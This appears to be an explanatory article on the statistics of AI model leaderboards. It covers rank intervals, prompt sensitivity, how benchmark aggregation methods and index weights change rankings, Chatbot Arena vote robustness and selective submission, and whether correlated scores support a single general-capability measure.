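A leaderboard of 16 models contains 120 pairs. If all the models were equally good and someone tested each pair at the 5% significance level, about six pairs would appear to differ by chance. Ranking many models therefore requires a stricter standard for each pair than comparing only two.

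A rank interval gives the range of ranks that a model could truly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Compare the model with every other model, using paired tests. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal.
2. Correct for the number of tests with Holm's method. With K tests and an error rate α, the smallest p-value must be at most α/K, the next at most α/(K − 1), and so on. The method stops at the first p-value that fails.
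3. Count the results. The model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

Suppose model C is third of five. The 5% error rate is split equally between the two directions, so the four tests in each direction share an α of 0.025. The p-values for A and B being better than C are 0.004 and 0.02. Only A is significantly better, because 0.004 is below 0.025/4 = 0.00625 but 0.02 is above 0.025/3 = 0.0083. The p-values for E and D being worse than C are 0.0001 and 0.007, which are below the same two thresholds, so both models are significantly worse. With one model significantly better, C's best possible rank is 1 + 1 = 2. With two significantly worse, its worst is 5 − 2 = 3.

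Even on a large benchmark, some differences between models with adjacent ranks may be due to chance. *evalci* (2026) compared the published MMLU scores of nine older models, each based on 14,042 questions, and corrected for making all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant, including GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1.3-point lead over Llama 3 8B. The comparisons could not be paired by question because the published totals do not show which questions each model got right. Pairing might have made more of the gaps significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines pairing, grouped questions and any number of models in one statistical analysis. For two models, it gives the same results as Miller's formulas.

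### Two leaderboards with their uncertainty

On the 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues could distinguish only 3 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking at the 95% level. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 86.7%, followed by o4-mini with 86.1% and DeepSeek-R1 with 84.0%. When they repeatedly resampled the problems and runs, Gemini came first in 57% of the resamples, o4-mini in 35% and DeepSeek-R1 in 11%. These add up to more than 100% because some resamples ended in a tie. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, and doing so could only have reduced the number of pairs they could distinguish.

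Models further apart on the leaderboard could be ranked more reliably. Nearly all the rank intervals spanned only two to four places. The top four models stayed ahead of the other twelve, although the order among the top three could not be determined from the data.

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer winner among nine models. They built 107 small benchmarks from records of AI agents at work. Most of these test whether a model avoids one particular mistake, such as retrying a failed job without reading the error log. They calculated the intervals by resampling the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times.

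| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 28.7 to 38.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 24.8 to 34.0 | 2 to 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 24.2 to 33.2 | 2 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.5% | 24.3 to 32.8 | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% | 23.4 to 31.1 | 2 to 5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 23.5% | 19.5 to 27.7 | 6 to 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 23.3% | 19.3 to 27.7 | 6 to 9 |
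| Kimi-K3 | 23.3% | 19.2 to 27.8 | 6 to 9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% | 19.1 to 26.9 | 6 to 9 |

The models fall into three groups: Opus 4.8 alone, the next four, and the last four. Opus came first in 99.9% of the resamples, although its interval overlaps those of the next four models. Every model's interval is wide because the benchmarks vary greatly in difficulty. But a hard benchmark lowers all the scores together, so comparing models on the same benchmarks (pairing) removes much of this variation. The interval for Opus's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points and excludes zero.

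The border between the second and third groups is less certain. GPT-5.6-Sol leads Doubao by 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4, but after a correction for all 36 pairs, this lead would probably not be distinguishable from chance.

Both teams computed their rank intervals by resampling, which can make the intervals too narrow when some models are equally good. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, resampled 95% intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. An interval counted as correct only if it included every rank that a tied model could hold. Intervals from their own method covered the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

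### Rank intervals for several tasks

Neuhof and Benjamini also combine a model's rank intervals from several tasks to predict where it would rank on a new one. They calculate the model's rank interval on each task, sort its best possible ranks and its worst possible ranks across the tasks, and discard the most extreme values at each end.

They tried this on the MMLU results that Maia Polo and colleagues had collected for 15 open models, treating each subject as a task. They made the predictions from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a narrow interval at the top, but most other models' ranks varied considerably by subject. In abstract algebra, the data could not separate any of the 15 models.

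The guarantee in this example is weak, since the intervals only have to cover a model's true rank on a new subject 45% of the time. A 90% guarantee would have required keeping the most extreme ranks from all 47 subjects, which would have made many of the intervals too wide to be useful. The guarantee also holds only if the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. That is plausible for another MMLU subject, but less so for a leaderboard of hand-picked benchmarks.

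### An interval covers only what the tester varied

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, shows how much a rank interval depends on what the calculation treats as a sample. It covers one benchmark and leaves combining several to future work. It uses the same MMLU results, limited to 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. With 100 prompt templates, that gives 570,000 graded answers per model.

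When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every mark as independent, they could clearly distinguish the models, but the resulting intervals apply only to these exact questions and prompts. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, the intervals widened, and three models could each have been fourth. When they instead treated the prompts as the sample, the intervals were narrow again, even with only 57 prompts. For these models, the choice of subjects made the ranking more uncertain than the choice of prompts did. But the narrow intervals describe each model's average over many prompts, so the order under any one prompt could still differ.

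With enough marks, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as two points, and testing whether the gap between two models exceeds it. Models within the margin count as equivalent for practical purposes.

An interval calculated from a single prompt does not include the effect of changing the prompt. Zhou and colleagues calculated their main intervals from a detailed prompt. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 54.1% of the programming problems, and the 95% interval for its accuracy on these exact problems was 51.5% to 56.7%. With a shorter prompt, it solved only 48.3% of the same problems and fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had led by 0.8 points. Most other models' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. More runs with the detailed prompt would have narrowed Gemini's interval but would not have accounted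 for the drop.

An uncertainty estimate accounts for the choice of prompt only if the tester runs several prompts and includes the variation between them. The same applies to scaffolds, which can add more uncertainty to a ranking of models than the choice of tasks does.

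## How does the method of combining benchmarks decide which model comes first?

When no model leads on every benchmark, which model comes first depends partly on how the tester combines the results. A model that wins a few benchmarks by large margins can rank first by average score but lower by number of wins, because a count of wins ignores the size of each lead. With some methods, the order of two models can also depend on which other models the tester includes. The choice of method rarely puts a weak model first, but it often determines the order of the best few.

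### Four ways to combine results

Suppose a tester has scores for K models on T benchmarks, and S(m, t) is the score of model m on benchmark t. Four methods are common:

- The plain average is (1/T) Σₜ S(m, t). A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight instead of by 1/T, and the weights add up to 1.
- The average of standardised scores is (1/T) Σₜ (S(m, t) − μₜ)/σₜ, where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' scores on benchmark t. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the total.
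- The mean win rate is W(m)/(T(K − 1)), where W(m) is the number of times model m beats another model on a benchmark. HELM's original leaderboard used it. The Borda count gives one point for each of these wins, so it always produces the same order.
- The Bradley–Terry method gives each model a rating θ and assumes that model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Software finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable. With those ratings, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Multiplying θ by about 174 converts it to the Elo scale.

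If every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the models in the same order as win rates do. The ratings are more useful on Chatbot Arena, where some models face stronger opponents than others, because they adjust for opponent strength.

The first three methods disagree about these invented scores:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average | Standardised average | Wins |
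|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 50 | **63.3** | −0.31 | 2 of 6 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 54 | 59.7 | **0.29** | **4 of 6** |
| C | 60 | 52 | 60 | 57.3 | 0.02 | 3 of 6 |

A has the highest average because it leads B by 20 points on benchmark 1. In the win rate, that lead counts as a single win, and B beats A on the other two benchmarks. Standardising the scores also favours B, because the standard deviation is 12.5 points on benchmark 1 and only 2.1 on benchmark 2. A's 20-point lead on benchmark 1 is therefore 1.6 standard deviations, while B's five-point lead on benchmark 2 is 2.4.

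If a company does all three kinds of task equally often and gains the same from each completed task, the average is the right measure, because A completes the most tasks. The win rate makes more sense when points on different benchmarks aren't comparable.

Now suppose the tester adds three weak models. They score 75, 80 and 85 on benchmark 1, between B and A, and 40 on each of the others. The scores of A, B and C stay the same, but their standing changes:

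| Model | Average | Standardised average | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **63.3** | **0.77** | **11 of 15** |
| B | 59.7 | 0.52 | 10 of 15 |
| C | 57.3 | 0.28 | 9 of 15 |

A beats the three newcomers on every benchmark and gains nine wins. B beats them on only two benchmarks and gains six, so A overtakes it on total wins. A also takes the lead on standardised scores. The newcomers' low scores raise the standard deviation on benchmark 2 from 2.1 to 6.3, which makes B's lead there count for less. Only the ranking by plain average stays the same. Something similar could happen on a real leaderboard if a developer entered several weak models with the same speciality.

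### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule based on rankings can always avoid problems of this kind. To apply the theorem here, we can treat the benchmarks as voters who each rank the models. Arrow showed that with three or more models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings.
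- If every benchmark puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single benchmark determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.

The win rate breaks the third condition, as the example with the three weak models showed. A majority rule, which puts A above B if A wins on most benchmarks, satisfies that condition but can break the first. If three benchmarks rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two benchmarks to one. The scores in the tables above don't produce a cycle. B beats every other model on two of the three benchmarks, so a majority rule would have ranked B first before and after the weak models were added.

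The theorem does not apply to the plain average, because an average uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For the same reason, the average breaks the third condition as stated. It meets a looser version, in which the order of A and B depends only on those two models' scores, so adding other models cannot change it. But the average treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on any other, and scales are often arbitrary. If stricter marking on benchmark 1 reduced A's lead over B from 20 points to 8, B would have the higher average, since it leads by nine points in total on the other two. This would happen even though the order of the models on each benchmark stayed the same. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility also holds for scores if the tester requires that rescaling each benchmark separately never change the ranking.

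The theorem means only that no rule avoids every problem for every possible set of rankings, so such reversals may still be rare. When all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order, each of the four methods reproduces that order, and adding more models cannot change it.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for this pattern in existing collections of benchmarks, seven of which combined scores and eleven of which combined rankings. They measured diversity by how much the tasks in a collection disagreed about the order of the models, and sensitivity by how much the overall ranking moved after changes that should be irrelevant. The more diverse collections were also more sensitive. One likely reason is that models with different strengths end up with similar totals, so a small change can reorder them. A tester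 could make a ranking very stable by using ten nearly identical tasks, but those tasks would provide little more information than one of them alone.

### The weights of a current index

Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its main index. These are the components of version 5, with the model that led each one when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it on 27 October:

| Component | What it tests | Weight | Leader |
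|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
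| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Each of six models leads at least one component, so a tester could rank any of them first by giving enough weight to a component it leads.

The company chooses components partly for their difficulty and partly to prevent developers from training for the test. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September because the best models had nearly solved it. In version 5, 60% of the weight goes to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45% in the previous version. The weights are also a judgement about what matters. GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks, had the largest weight in June, at 20%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its weight was down to 10% by September, and version 5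 omits it.

The scale of each component also affects its influence. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point Elo lead therefore adds 0.05 to the component score and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,500 instead would increase the 0.75 points to a full point, the same effect as raising the weight to 20%.

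Selecting questions can have a similar effect, as in CritPt. The full test has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40, leaving out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30 questions, but one solves four more of the remaining 40. The gap is 5.7 percentage points on the full test and 10 on the 40-question subset. Removing the easy questions leaves the models' order on CritPt unchanged but increases the test's effect on the gap between their index scores by 75%.

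### Would other weights change the leader?

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at its launch with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. A moderate change in the weights would have put Astra ahead. Astra scored higher on both science tests, with 63% to Opus's 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72% to 61% on CritPt. With the published weights, Astra's combined science score was 66.6 and Opus's was 59.8.

If Opus's overall lead was exactly one point, it must have led by an average of 3.6 points in the other three categories. Let w be the weight of science, with the other categories sharing the rest equally. The lead of Opus is then

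3.6 × (1 − w) − 6.8 × w,

which is one point at the actual weight of 25% and zero at about 35%. Anyone who gave science more than 35% of the weight would have ranked Astra first. The published totals are rounded, so the true threshold could be anywhere from just over 25% to about 42%. It may also be somewhat higher because Astra's CritPt score comes from its "high" effort setting, while its total comes from "max".

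Larger gaps are much harder to reverse by reweighting the benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Astra by 67% to 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scored only 46 on the index. Terminal-Bench would have to make up about 62% of the index for Kimi to overtake Astra, and few buyers would want that unless they planned to use the model mainly on a command line.

Some large changes in weight are reasonable, though. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for six professional fields, with weights that reflect how often each capability appears in the work. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the main index and 35% of the strategy and operations index. Coding tests make up a quarter of the main index, but among the professional indices, only the engineering index includes them.

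Changing the components can matter even more than changing the weights. The order of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reversed as the index went through three versions in eight weeks:

| Version | Introduced in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4 September | First | Second |
| 4.3 | 9 September | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | 27 October | 49 | 57 |

Version 4.3 introduced AutomationBench-AA and a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, and Astra beat Fable 5.1 on both. Version 5 removed SciCode, a scientific coding test on which Artificial Analysis had found Fable 5.1 stronger, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra came first. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model scores 50 on version 5 at its second-highest effort setting and 49 at its highest. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also tied with Astra at 53 in September, according to Artificial Analysis'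 *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but scored 50 to Astra's 57 on version 5.

Smaller revisions usually don't change the top of the ranking. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers, scores rose slightly and Claude Opus 5 stayed first.

The leaders have changed again since October. In mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 points, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Fable 5.2 beats Astra on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and the knowledge part of AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of the index. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports, so a tester who gave enough weight to scientific research tasks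 would put Astra first.

Another composite published that month does put GPT-6.2 Astra first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to have the greatest effect, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. They also describe Astra as bad at software engineering, so a company choosing a coding model might do better with one that ranks lower overall.

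A tester can fit a statistical scale to the results, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, instead of setting weights by hand. Someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

### When two votes change the winner

Ratings based on votes don't require a list of benchmarks or weights for them. On Chatbot Arena, each person decides what to ask and which answer is better. But the platform still has to combine the votes, and a model's rating depends on its results against many different opponents.

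Huang and colleagues, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to move first place from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview.

In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, not to the other leader. One voter had asked how to make Python classes that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. The other had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7b. Two votes involving weak models therefore decided which leader came first, much as the three weak models did in the invented example.

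Upsets have this much influence because, in the Bradley–Terry method, each vote pulls a model's rating up or down in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win pulls its rating up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels out 19 wins.

Even so, two votes cannot change a rating much. Removing a few votes changes θ by roughly the sum of their pulls divided by n × p(1 − p), where n is the model's total number of votes and p(1 − p) is averaged over its matches. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes and p(1 − p) averages 0.2. Removing two such losses raises θ by 1.9/1,000, or about a third of an Elo point, while the rating's standard error is 174/√1,000, or 5.5 Elo points. If these figures are typical, the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and a rank interval would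 have shown that either could be first.

The result is also a worst case, because removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. It is good evidence that a tiny lead isn't meaningful, but it does little to show that the broader ranking is unreliable.

On MT-Bench, which also uses human votes, Huang and colleagues had to remove about 2.7% of the votes to change which model came first. They suggest that expert voters and carefully written questions made the ranking more robust. But a wider gap between the top two models would have the same effect, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

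### Choosing which version to enter

A developer can also gain an advantage by testing several versions of a model and entering the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had allowed a few companies to test versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Part of the benefit is luck, through the same winner's curse that affects the choice of prompts. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and each gets 2,000 votes. If p(1 − p) is 0.2, each rating has a standard error of 174/√(2,000 × 0.2) = 8.7 Elo points. The highest of 27 independent ratings is on average about two standard errors too high, so the company would gain about 17 points without making a better model.

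The platform, now called Arena, replied that this selection bias "vanishes rapidly". The part due to luck does shrink quickly if the model keeps collecting votes after its release. After another 20,000 votes, the original 2,000 would make up an eleventh of the total, and the 17 points would shrink to fewer than two. But until then the model's rank is misleadingly high, and a high rank attracts the most attention during launch week.

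New votes do not remove the rest of the advantage. In practice the 27 versions would differ in quality, and a company that tries many is more likely to find one that voters like. Its higher rating would then reflect a real difference in how much people like its answers. The ranking is accurate for a buyer who wants to know which answers people like, but as a comparison of developers it favours those who could make more attempts.

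Singh and colleagues also object to how the platform distributed its data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to train models on the kinds of requests Arena's voters make, a form of the test practice that raises scores on ordinary benchmarks.

A related problem had already arisen when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The platform publicly released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the version of Maverick that people could download, and said it would change its policies. Collecting more votes on the experimental version would not have fixed the problem, because the result would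 have been a more precise score for a different model from the one people could download.

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release, within the limits of its system, and to mark models it had retired from voting. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, now limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, and it has kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025.

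These changes make it harder to repeat the Maverick episode and easier for outsiders to check the ratings. Letting every developer test several versions is fairer than letting only a few do so, but it does little to help a small developer that can afford to train only one or two.

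## Do correlated benchmark scores justify a single measure of general capability?

Correlated scores justify using a single measure to tell weak models from strong ones and to track progress over several years. They do not prove that models have one underlying ability. A single measure can also misrank two similar models for a particular task.

The case for a single number is strong. Benchmarks that test very different things still correlate positively, so a model's results on some of them predict its results on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested this on four benchmarks of practical work, such as office tasks and customer service. A model's average on the eleven other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its score on the one left out. Different data can also produce similar rankings. *Messier* (2026) uses a collection of agent results to rank 74 models, and its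 ranking has a Spearman's rho of 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, about 82% of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

### Principal components and factor analysis

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. Suppose benchmarks X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, and we measure both in standard deviations from the mean, so each has a variance of 1. The first component is (X + Y)/√2, where dividing by √2 makes the squared weights add to 1. Its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8 out of a total of 2, or 90%. The second component, (X − Y)/√2, captures the other 10%. It shows whether a model is better at X or at Y, whatever its overall level.

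If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component captures a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

Zhu analysed 421 model configurations from Artificial Analysis' July 2026 leaderboard, 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. With that average, the formula predicts that the first component will capture 81% of the variance, and it captured 79.4%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing high correlations, and it adds little further evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but those scores also came from Artificial Analysis.

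Even random data have a largest component, so a common check called parallel analysis keeps only the components that are larger than those in random data of the same size. In Zhu's data, the first component had as much variance as 9.53 benchmarks, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The second had as much as 0.91 benchmarks, below its threshold of 1.57. This supports a single dimension, although a second would be hard to detect with only 96 configurations.

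Factor analysis starts from an explicit assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, a model's standardised score on benchmark b is

λ_b × g + e_b,

where g is the model's level on the general factor, λ_b is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it depends on the factor), and e_b is everything specific to that benchmark, including chance. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If one factor is not enough to reproduce the correlations, the analyst adds more. The number also depends on the rule for when to stop. Zhu notes that earlier researchers found three factors in one set of models and eight in another.

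### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These methods work best when every model has taken every benchmark, which is rare, because testers seldom run new models on old benchmarks or old models on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

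1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
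| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better, but WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

The index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and model P scores 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, P's capability is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 22 points more difficult. Now suppose model Q takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, while model R takes only the hard one and scores 73%. Q's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and R's is 10 points above the hard one's, so R is 32 points ahead of Q.

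The software estimates all these quantities together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now also calculates a 90% credible interval for each model. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

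The index reproduces most scores well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues had used most of these scores to fit the index, so predicting METR's time horizons is a harder test. They fitted the relationship between the index and time horizons on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Used alone, the 18 benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average. However, time horizons and the index have both risen steadily for years, so this is better evidence about progress over time than about differences between models released in the same month.

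The index has several weaknesses. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so it describes models at their best rather than in a typical configuration. The index can also misrate specialised models, because it is based on the assumption that the same capability determines a model's scores on every benchmark. A coding specialist tested mainly on coding benchmarks would get too high a rating. Its rating would fall if it were tested on many other benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may have low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

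Epoch AI's score is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts it with the time horizon, which has a concrete meaning in hours of human work. Epoch AI can combine many more benchmarks because its score doesn't have to correspond to a concrete quantity like this.

### What the general factor tracks

The common factor could predict many benchmark scores and still reflect something other than general capability. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure. For example, a maths benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect how well models do maths rather than whether they have seen the questions before.

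Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor in Zhu's data. When Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

Among older open models, larger models tend to score higher on the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

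Among children aged 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill all correlate because all three increase with age. A "general growth" score would reliably distinguish five-year-olds from fifteen-year-olds, but it would be much less useful for telling which of two ten-year-olds was better at arithmetic. Differences in release date and size could produce a general factor among models, just as age does among these children.

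Even so, the factor partly reflects real differences in capability. Newer and larger models are better at most tasks, so removing the effect of date or size also removes some of those differences. The correlations also remain positive after the effect is removed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component of five benchmarks explained 90% of the variance among 19 models, and 77% after he removed a linear trend over time.

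Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor stands in for model size and makes the scores harder to explain. When he included size in the analysis and converted the scores to a log-odds scale, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But he found almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%) when he converted the scores and left size out. The conversion therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, which weakens the argument that size explains it.

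### Evidence for more than one dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in the data behind the index. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second, named "Claudiness", gave positive weight to agent tasks, such as using a computer, and negative weight to vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

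The second component was only borderline significant in parallel analysis. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from the results of similar models, so some of the structure may come from those estimates. But the pattern also appears in individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. These results are consistent with Anthropic concentrating more on coding and Google more on images.

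A dimension too small to pass parallel analysis can still improve predictions. Zhu tested this on the four practical benchmarks with ridge regression, a linear method that predicts each score from a weighted sum. Replacing the average of the other scores with three factors raised the share of variation explained from 77% to 81% and reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). With methods that build decision trees, the same change raised the error by about 0.2.

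The linear methods deserve more weight because they predicted better even from the average alone, and decision trees usually need more than 96 examples. Zhu found a gain with every number of factors from two to five. The three factors also improved linear predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information is not limited to practical work. The source of that information is less clear because Zhu left out only one benchmark at a time, so the method could use one edition of Terminal-Bench to predict another.

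Larger samples of open models support a general factor plus more specific ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures using over 4,000 models and six benchmarks. On held-out answers, predictions from a single factor gave a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 95% for a general factor plus one for each benchmark. However, many of these models are modified copies of the same few originals, so the sample contains much less independent information than its size suggests.

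Krakauer argues that the general factor weakened as developers began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and analysed MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a programming test) within each:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

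The last figure is almost worthless as evidence, because with four models and four benchmarks, the first component of unrelated random scores would explain about 60% of the variance on average. The fall from 92% to 80% rests on more models, but the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, so a narrower range of scores may have lowered the correlations. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single growing dataset, the first component stayed above 90%. No second component passed parallel analysis in any period large enough to test.

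A 2026 extension of the Epoch index estimates ability on four dimensions (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests) and includes results from people. It predicts held-out scores much better than a single dimension does, partly because most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can fit both groups, but this does not show that four dimensions are needed to compare models only with each other.

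The four abilities are also hard to identify, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. Adding dimensions describes the data better but makes the estimates for individual models less certain.

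### One ability, or many trained together?

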